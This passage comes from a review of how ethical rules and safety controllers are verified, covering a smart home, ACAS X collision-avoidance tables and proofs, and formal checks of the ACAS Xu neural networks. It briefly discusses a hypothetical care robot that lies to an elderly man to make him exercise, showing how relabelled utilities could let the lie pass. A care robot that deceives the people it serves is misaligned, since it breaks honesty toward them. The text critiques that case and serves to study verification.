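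The repaired model correctly permits evacuation, but the same kind of change could also permit manipulation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a care robot that tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of 5. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to his health. But a designer could give the belief a utility of zero and assign the −1 to a further consequence, such as "Mr Smith has been deceived". The lie would then pass every condition, although nothing about the situation had changed. Someone therefore has to judge which harms really are further consequences.

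Another strict principle leads to the same difficulty. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalise one based on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a plan is wrong if it ends with any harm that another plan would have avoided. If staying in danger counts as a harm, this principle forbids doing nothing in the fire. But it also forbids turning on the lights, because the cost of doing so is a harm the house could have avoided, so the house again has no permissible option.

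### Why approving every line was not enough

Supporters of explicit ethical rules often argue that stakeholders, the people a system affects, can read and approve its rules and values. The system would then be "correct by construction" and need no further verification. In her slides, Dennis asks what is left to prove if stakeholders have approved the encoding.

The smart home is a strong counterexample because every line looks right. Lights use electricity, people need light to find their way out, and safety matters much more than the electricity bill. Few people would object to the principle, which bans using harm as a means. The refusal to evacuate appears only when someone combines the lines and works through the conditions.

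Better explanations for stakeholders might not have helped. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the conditions themselves, and two of the four people who wrote the Juno paper, Lindner and Bentzen, had helped create HERA.

Dennis and Fisher say that it might help if designers questioned stakeholders more carefully, but that this is not always possible, particularly if a system learns its users' values over time. They suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever those values change, and warn people if the results look wrong. A model checker suits this task because it can produce a counterexample, a specific situation where the change causes trouble. A warning that the new values count too heavily against using the lights in a night-time evacuation is much easier to judge than a list of utilities.

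Sign-off also does not settle whose approval counts. In their ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask who is left out when designers consult stakeholders, and what protects people if the encoding fails to capture their values. Guests and firefighters, for instance, may be in the house during a fire without having seen its settings.

### Checking the verdicts

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth checking into two classes. The first concerns whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly. In one example, a robot chooses between two or three tasks according to Asimov's laws. For every pair of tasks and each law, the checker tried all three possibilities: the first task was better, the second was better, or they were equal. It confirmed, for instance, that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

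A check of this kind would not have exposed the problem in the smart home, because refusing to evacuate is the correct result of applying double effect to that model. Properties in the second class concern whether the rules give acceptable answers in chosen scenarios. For the smart home, Dennis and colleagues wrote

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)),

where □ and B have the same meanings as in the drone's properties, ◇ means "eventually" and D means "the agent has attempted". In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt an evacuation. They proved this for the utilitarian agent and for a Kantian agent that used utilitarian reasoning to choose among the permitted actions. They report no such proof for double effect.

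A house could satisfy even this property without getting people out safely. It could attempt an evacuation in total darkness, when nobody could find the door. It could also wait an hour, since "eventually" sets no deadline, or never detect the fire. A more useful property would require people to be outside within a few minutes of a fire starting, but checking this closed-loop property would require a model of the fire, the building and the people.

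Finding such a fault also requires someone to think of a scenario that reveals it. In the smart home, an ordinary evening would have done so. According to Dennis's slides, being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. The lights have a value of −1 and are the means to that benefit, so the principle of double effect would forbid switching them on and leave the residents in the dark. Other scenarios are harder to find because the model cannot represent them. A checker can try every combination of the facts in the model, but this model contains no power cuts, blocked stairs or residents who cannot walk, and it assumes that the lights come on whenever the house switches them on.

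Automated checks for badly formed rules can help a little. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* describes a way to find missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. A similar check would detect that the smart-home model refers to danger without defining what causes it. It would not flag the line that gives the cost of the lights, because that line is well formed.

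### Learning a principle from ethicists

Designers could instead start from verdicts on cases and have a computer find a principle that fits them. Anderson and Anderson built GenEth to do this. As described earlier, it compares two options by their differences on each ethical feature. Ethicists discuss cases with the program and say which action they prefer. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit examples, to find a principle consistent with all the cases.

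GenEth would probably have handled the fire correctly. Evacuating with the lights on is much better for safety than doing nothing and only slightly worse for electricity use, and GenEth does not consider whether the lights are a means to an end. Its principle is also explicit, so it can justify a choice by citing the differences that decided it. But the principle only has to fit the cases the ethicists discussed. If none of those involved a large gain in safety and a small loss elsewhere, GenEth's choice in the fire would depend on how the program happened to generalise.

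Anderson and Anderson checked their principles with their ethical Turing test, in which the ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that GenEth captures much of what ethicists think about the kinds of cases in the test, but weak evidence about emergencies, because a disagreement over a medication reminder lowers the percentage as much as one over leaving someone in a fire.

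In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many areas where autonomous machines are likely to work. That seems right for a house fire, where hardly anyone would put saving electricity ahead of the residents' safety. Consensus is less obvious for the drone if it must endanger either one pedestrian or an aircraft with people aboard.

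GenEth has also controlled a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a care setting. According to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, the robot repeatedly chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of problems. Notifying an overseer is the closest of these to an emergency response, and it leaves the hard decision to a person.

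### Hybrids and a governor for robot arms

More recent proposals combine learned judgement with fixed rules. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) argues that written rules work badly in ambiguous situations, while a single reward can hide conflicts between values and encourage a machine to exploit the measure. In the system it proposes, a guard first removes actions that break non-negotiable rules. A second component then chooses between a policy trained to show stable good habits and one that maximises good outcomes. The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. The system would also have the smart home's problem if its guard enforced double effect, because the guard would reject the evacuation before either policy could choose it.

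Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, did build and test a hybrid, for robot arms. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Given a description of a task, the model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score,

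R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V,

where U is the model's uncertainty (one minus the larger of its two probabilities) and V is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a preset threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

With only two classes, the formula's R always rises when p rises, so any threshold on R is equivalent to some threshold on p. The governor therefore depends almost entirely on the language model's judgement, and the explicit part of the hybrid is a single comparison with a threshold.

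In the reported test, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unsafe descriptions, for an overall accuracy of about 73%. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable descriptions and missed 419 unsafe ones, about a third of the unsafe total. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with that miss rate. They also report that the model's error on new examples (its validation loss) rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 during training while its error on the training examples fell. They acknowledge that this suggests overfitting.

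They tested the governor on simulated robot-arm tasks with different levels of hazard and different distances from people, and report that tasks involving possible physical harm consistently got high scores. They report no trials on a physical robot or in emergencies. The governor works from a written description of the task, not the scene around the arm, so it would not react to a fire unless the description mentioned one. Its only response to danger is to move the arm to the safe pose, which would be the wrong choice if the arm were keeping a patient from falling.

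## Aircraft collision avoidance from a table of costs

People can read the rules that governed the drone and the smart home, even if nobody foresaw all their results. Airliners are moving towards a different kind of controller. Their established collision warning system, TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows handwritten logic, while its successor, ACAS X (the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System), uses a table that a computer calculated from a list of costs. Both systems advise the pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed, and neither gives advice about turning.

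### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision avoidance system on both aircraft, told that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people aboard died.

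The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. Engineers also improved the logic that reverses an advisory when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

An early proof about TCAS, by Lygeros and Lynch in 1997, derived a minimum vertical gap between two aircraft by assuming that one had an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. TCAS gave the two crews at Überlingen such advisories, but one crew did not follow its advisory.

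*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, so engineers cannot wait for accidents to find out whether a new version of TCAS is better. TCAS is also hard to revise because its developers built the logic by hand over many years, and nobody can now reconstruct the reasons for some of its rules. This weakens the usual argument for rule-based controllers, that people can inspect them, because a reader can see what such a rule does but not whether it is still needed.

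### Computing the table

ACAS X begins with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a situation that develops in steps, partly by choice and partly by chance. The model consists of states, actions, probabilities and costs. A state specifies how far apart the aircraft are at one moment, how fast they are closing, how fast each is climbing or descending, and which advisory the pilot already has. The actions are 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot. The probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

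The model includes chance because the sensors are noisy and pilots vary in how they respond (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

The designers attach a large cost to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They attach small costs to interruptions, such as issuing an advisory or reversing one. The computer then finds the lowest expected total cost from each state:

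J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and J(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onward. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards from the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known. The computer works out the best action one step before the end, then the step before that, and so on.

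The result is a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, interpolates between the scores at the nearest grid points and, using some additional rules, picks the advisory with the best score.

### What the costs decide

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an NMAC costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and an alert cuts the risk of an NMAC tenfold. If the risk without an alert is p, not alerting has an expected cost of p and alerting has an expected cost of 0.01 + p/10. Alerting has the lower expected cost when 0.9p > 0.01, or when p is above about 1.1%.

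| Risk without an alert | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of alerting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0105 | Silence |
| 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.0111 | Almost equal |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.015 | Alert |

At the threshold, it takes 100 alerts to avoid one NMAC, which is the ratio of the two costs. If the designers halved the cost of an alert, the threshold would fall to about 0.6% and they would accept 200 alerts for each NMAC avoided.

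The trade-off is harder to see when the system can wait. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the other aircraft will keep climbing, and a 10% risk of an NMAC if it does, so the overall risk is 2%. The other aircraft's path will be clear in a few seconds, but an alert then will cut the risk only fivefold, rather than tenfold. Alerting now costs 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. Waiting, and alerting only if the other aircraft keeps climbing, costs 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.006. Waiting is therefore optimal. It avoids four out of five alerts but doubles the risk of an NMAC from 0.2% to 0.4%.

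The computer correctly followed the costs it was given, and the designers made the ethical choice when they set those costs. If they put every reduction in risk ahead of pilots' convenience, the system would alert almost constantly. One of the ACAS X developers told the Flight Safety Foundation that they could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, but that the system also has to be operationally suitable.

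Unnecessary alerts can also be dangerous. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, TCAS alerts so often that many pilots switch its advisories off. A cost on alerts is therefore partly a safety measure, since it gives pilots less reason to disable them. One set of costs does not suit every situation, as the values that engineers tuned for cruising flight worked badly on these approaches.

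A fairly small group of organisations chose the costs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed the system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, the MITRE Corporation and others, according to APL's *ACAS X*. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) of Lincoln Laboratory aimed to make the system suitable and acceptable in operation as well as safe.

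The evidence for tuning came largely from simulation. Engineers use radar recordings to build an encounter model, which generates realistic pairs of flight paths. They then simulate the sensors and the warning logic on each pair and record whether an alert or an NMAC follows. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) give a timeline of these models, in which one data set has 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites and two others have fewer than 2,500 each.

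Half a million simulated encounters are good evidence of how often a system will bother pilots, but weaker evidence about a collision like the one at Überlingen, unless the simulation includes a crew that flies against its advisory. Engineers can also search for failures, for example with a method called adaptive stress testing.

### Proving which advice is safe

A table is optimal only for the model and costs used to compute it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wanted a check that depended on neither. They point out that earlier researchers had model-checked a version of the Markov decision process, so that check inherited many of the model's assumptions and would have to be repeated for every new version.

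They could not verify the table directly because it defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, which produce at least half a trillion cases. Instead, they worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is where the other aircraft can be without any danger of an NMAC if the pilot complies. Once they had proved the safe region correct, they could compare it with the table's advice.

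The proof uses a zone shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must stay outside this zone. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot starts to comply within a set time and with a set minimum acceleration. For a first advisory, the ACAS X specification sets these values at five seconds and a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

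The advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" requires a climb rate of at least 25 feet per second. An aircraft that starts level and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared) reaches that rate in about 3 seconds. If it then holds that rate, it has gained 25t − 39 feet t seconds after starting the climb, so it needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the intruder is level at the same height and the pilot flies level for the full five seconds before responding, the advisory must come at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal gap shrinks to 500 feet.

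This is the least the pilot may do. A pilot who climbs faster only gets further above the intruder, so an intruder that is safely below the slowest permitted climb is safely below all of them. The full proof also allows for a pilot who drifts the wrong way before responding. In outline, the theorem is

safe region → [encounter] (|r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft),

where r is the horizontal distance, h is the difference in height and the square brackets mean "after every possible course of". The researchers checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for reasoning about systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Unlike the proof about the drone, this one includes speeds, distances and delays, so it establishes a closed-loop property.

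To compare the region with billions of states, they also needed a version that a computer could evaluate quickly, without considering every future moment. They derived this version by hand and proved it equivalent to the original. In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) later automated this step for polygon-shaped vehicles moving in two dimensions.

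### Where the table fell outside the safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues published a first comparison in 2015, examining 4,461,600 head-on states in version 12 of the table. The advice fell outside the safe region in 44,306 of them. The paper reports this as 1.2%, but its counts give 0.99%. In 11,524 of these states, the intruder was too close for any advisory to work, but in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

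In one of these states, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second. If nobody acts, the aircraft reach the same height after about 10 seconds, while still some 1,900 feet apart horizontally, and are about 560 feet apart vertically when they pass. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off about 70 feet higher, and the intruder would pass roughly 30 feet overhead.

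*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, a preprint, describes another case, in which the advice was not to descend faster than 2,000 feet per minute. A pilot climbing at 1,180 feet per minute would already be complying and would fly into a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The advice "do not climb" would have prevented it.

The designers of ACAS X objected that many of these counterexamples were false alarms. The system gives mild advice early in an encounter because it can strengthen or reverse that advice later, as in the waiting strategy from the toy example. Jeannin and colleagues agreed and defined a weaker standard, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They then checked version 13 of the table against both standards, with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

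| Comparison | States checked | A safe alternative existed | No advisory met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12, first advisory only | 4,461,600 | 32,782 (0.7%) | 11,524 (0.3%) |
| Version 13, first advisory only | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) | 10.4 to 13.5 billion (5% to 7%) |
| Version 13, with later corrections | About 648 billion | 31.6 to 898.7 million (0.005% to 0.14%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion (about 2%) |

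The drop from billions of counterexamples to millions supports the designers' objection. The system still had time to correct most of the questionable advice.

In one of the remaining, more worrying cases, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet higher, and both aircraft are descending, the intruder at 3,000 feet per minute and the pilot's own aircraft at 2,000. The advisory from the table is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would keep catching up. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot would respond after five seconds and could act on a second advisory two seconds later. Under those assumptions, no later advisory could prevent an NMAC, but an initial advisory of "do not descend" or a climb would have prevented it.

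These percentages are shares of grid points, some of which an aircraft may almost never meet, so they are not collision rates. A counterexample also does not always lead to an NMAC, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The check could also miss problems, because it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and examined only the grid points, although ACAS X usually interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The proof covers the safe regions, but nobody has yet proved that the table always stays inside them.

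The results were still useful to the ACAS X team. The team ran many of the first counterexamples through the complete system, and later advisories resolved a good number of them. The team had already found the "do not climb" problem in simulation and was correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues also turned the harder counterexamples into short test encounters for the team. The safe regions do not depend on the version of the table, so the team can repeat the comparison after each revision.

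If the model of flight itself changes, somebody has to redo the proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) presents a method for models of the same general kind that carries a safety proof over to a revised model, sometimes automatically and sometimes with a new proof of only the part that changed.

### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

The least realistic assumption in this work is that the intruder flies straight. The intruder's pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision and may choose the same direction, as happened to the Boeing at Überlingen.

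*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a two-player game. ACAS X issues an advisory, the pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own and may change it any number of times. The pilot wins if no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs. The intruder is not trying to collide, but a strategy that wins against every possible intruder also prevents an NMAC when the intruder's pilot is confused.

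The pilot has to choose first, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. Let a be the minimum acceleration that an advisory assumes and c the intruder's maximum acceleration. The winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate upwards at a + c until the aircraft are separating vertically at the required rate, and then at c to maintain that rate. In the first phase, the pilot's upward acceleration relative to the intruder is at least (a + c) − c = a, even if the intruder accelerates upwards at c. This is the same relative motion as in the earlier proof, which assumed that the intruder flew straight, so the safe region from that proof still applies.

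Under this strategy, if a is a quarter of gravity and the intruder can also accelerate at a quarter of gravity, the pilot has to accelerate at half of gravity, twice the rate assumed in the specification. The theorem proves that a pilot could always escape, but not that an ordinary response would be enough. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger claim, that every response would work, is false if the pilot is not paying attention.

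They proved seven versions of the theorem, in which the intruder flies straight, manoeuvres vertically or manoeuvres horizontally. Several important assumptions remain:

- The pilot's aircraft must be able to out-accelerate the intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.
- The version that allows for later corrections covers vertical manoeuvres by the intruder but not horizontal ones.
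- There are only two aircraft, and the pilot's own aircraft never turns to escape.
- The model limits acceleration but represents only the relative vertical speed, so it cannot include a maximum rate of climb. A heavy airliner that is already climbing as fast as it can may be unable to follow the winning strategy.

Cleaveland and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table. Their result makes the standard for good advice more realistic but does not show how often the table meets it.

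### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

ACAS X is now a family of systems. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists Xa for commercial planes, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters and urban air taxis. RTCA, which writes technical standards for US aviation, published requirements for Xa in 2018 and for Xu in 2020, which manufacturers can now build to. But airlines replace such equipment slowly, and most airliners in service in 2026 still carry TCAS.

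The table's size is also a problem because aircraft computers have limited memory. For ACAS Xu, researchers have tried to replace the table with neural networks that approximate its scores.

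## The same task given to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, gives the remote pilot one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn, or a strong left or right turn. Its table of scores grows exponentially with the number of variables, and replacing the table with neural networks cuts the storage by a factor of about 1,000 (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

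An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but nobody can list a network's answers to every possible input. Simulating any finite number of encounters therefore leaves some inputs untested.

### From a table to 45 networks

Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of these values with the five possible previous advisories. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring this design.

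Each network takes the five remaining numbers and returns a score for each advisory, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Six layers of 50 neurons connect the inputs to the scores. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), written max(0, z) for a total z. Each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, so all 45 need roughly 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number.

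A network can copy the scores closely and still give the wrong advice, because a tiny error can reverse the order of the two best advisories when their scores are almost equal. When Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks for a simplified system with five turn advisories, they penalised such errors heavily. Underrating the best advisory was penalised more than 160 times as much as a harmless error of the same size, and overrating a worse one was penalised more than 40 times as much.

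For a second simplified system, which advised climbs and descents, Julian and Kochenderfer cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. That figure does not show where the networks and the table disagreed. Some disagreements may be harmless because two advisories are equally good, but others may come seconds before a collision.

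### How a verifier handles a network

Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to bound each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but inconclusive, because it does not account for the two neurons never being positive together. The verifier can get a tighter bound by treating the cases where the first neuron is on and off separately.

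| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is zero or more | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x is negative | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, which computers handle well, but there are too many cases to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical verifiers use quickly computed bounds to find the neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the region of interest, and split only some of the others into separate on and off cases.

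In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. It searches for an input that satisfies the network's equations but violates the property being checked. If none exists, the property holds. They tried it on prototype ACAS Xu networks with ten properties. One requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and another requires a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. Researchers have since made these properties a standard test of 186 checks, with four properties applied to all 45 networks and six to one network each. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

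These are open-loop properties, and Julian and Kochenderfer, who both worked on Reluplex, call them sanity checks. Failing them would make a network suspect, but a network that passes may still steer a drone into a collision over the following minute.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used Reluplex, but they used software to choose what to check. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories into clusters and checked whether the network gave the same advisory throughout each cluster's region. They proved this for 125 regions. For another 52, they proved only that the network never gave one particular wrong advisory. They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn when the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", and the system's developers confirmed these errors.

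### Searching backwards from a collision

Proving that the aircraft do not collide also requires tracking their movements. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for their two simplified systems by bounding what the networks might advise, calculating everywhere the aircraft could then be, and repeating the calculation for later moments. Their method deliberately overestimates the possibilities, so if the overestimate contains no near mid-air collision (NMAC), the real system cannot reach one either. They proved both systems safe within limits on how sharply the aircraft manoeuvre, and their method could include pilot delay and sensor error. But they assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder in the horizontal analysis, and an intruder in level flight in the vertical analysis.

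Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks over the full range of speeds used in their training, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They also assumed that the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. Real conditions would be much worse, but under these assumptions only the advice can cause a collision.

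The method changes the system slightly by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network, so every situation in one grid cell gets the same advisory. Since the number of cells is finite, a computer can run the network on each one without analyzing its neurons. This works for networks of any size or type.

The search then goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all the possible NMACs into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200.
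2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations and discard any in which they would have given a different advisory from the one that led to the collision.
4. Repeat from the situations that are left. If none are left, nothing leads to that collision. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a route from a normal start to a collision.

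Such a route might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each route on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process must end, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one.

Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow drone, and the aircraft collide even though the system commands a turn at once. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier. However, the late start may not fully explain the collision, because even the fastest intruder takes over 45 seconds to cover ten nautical miles. If a drone flying at 100 feet per second along the intruder's line held a strong turn for that long, it would end up more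 than 3,000 feet to one side. The later advisories may therefore matter as much as the late start.

Bak and Tran found a second case more worrying, in which the intruder comes up from behind while the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then commands a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Engineers often judge these systems by comparing the number of NMACs with and without them over many simulations, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

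In a third case, the encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, so its bearing value jumps from −180 to +180 degrees although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

### Safe at some speeds

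Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove a narrower claim. They proved that the rounded system is safe for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second against intruders of any speed in the range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system with the drone flying at 964.1 feet per second.

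The proof also does not cover the original networks, which might give different advice between grid points. Keeping the rounding step in the finished product could avoid this gap, though it would usually make the controller perform slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest that such a design might appeal to certification authorities because it behaves like a large lookup table.

Bak and Tran proved in about a minute that the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks is safe at the two fixed speeds from Julian and Kochenderfer's study, 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof is correct, but it would have been misleading about the system as a whole.

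### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also searched for collisions by simulating encounters with starting positions and speeds chosen at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same height, and another 100 batches with their vertical separation shrinking.

| | Same height | Separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe encounters per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
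| Fastest drone in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the aircraft were at the same height, about one encounter in 88,000 was unsafe. The rate fell to about one in 21 million when their vertical separation was shrinking, because a randomly chosen start was unsafe only if the aircraft also reached the same height at exactly the wrong moment. A typical test of 1.5 million such encounters would therefore have found no unsafe ones.

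The same-height simulations also missed collisions with slower intruders. In the collisions they found, the intruder's average speed was 997.8 feet per second and the drone's was 133.4. (One sentence in the paper swaps these speeds.) None involved an intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390.1. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous.

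These counts do not estimate the risk in service, because real aircraft do not fly at random speeds. In an earlier evaluation with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, the probability of an NMAC was about one in 10,000 encounters. But that evaluation could not separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the advice.

Bak and Tran tested early prototype networks, trained on an early version of the table, so their result is not evidence that the 2020 ACAS Xu standard is unsafe. They also searched only the networks, so a given collision might come from the table, from the networks' imperfect copy of it, or from the way the designers encoded the inputs. The lasting lesson is that these networks could still cause collisions after five years as the field's favourite example, mostly for open-loop proofs.

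### Proofs with no time limit

Many closed-loop methods follow a system for only a few seconds, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) removed this limit by using differential dynamic logic for the physics and an ordinary network verifier for the network. KeYmaera X, the program that checked the safe regions for ACAS X, is based on the same logic.

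The running example is a car following another car that travels at constant speed. Researchers begin with a control envelope, a set of rules defining which actions are allowed in each situation without choosing among them. In a simplified version, the car must keep a gap larger than v²/2B, where v is the speed at which it is closing in and B is its strongest braking. Suppose the closing speed is 20 metres per second and the brakes can reduce it by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 40 metres to stop closing in. If the gap is 50 metres, coasting for one second would leave 30 metres, so the envelope requires braking now. If the gap is 70 metres, coasting for one second would leave 50 metres, so the car may coast or brake.

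The logic proves that any controller that stays within the envelope always keeps the gap. The remaining open-loop question is whether the network chooses an allowed action for every gap and speed that satisfies the condition. If it does, the condition still holds at the next decision and at every later one. The v² in the condition is a problem because standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues solved this by breaking such a question into linear pieces and using exact reasoning where an approximation might hide a counterexample.

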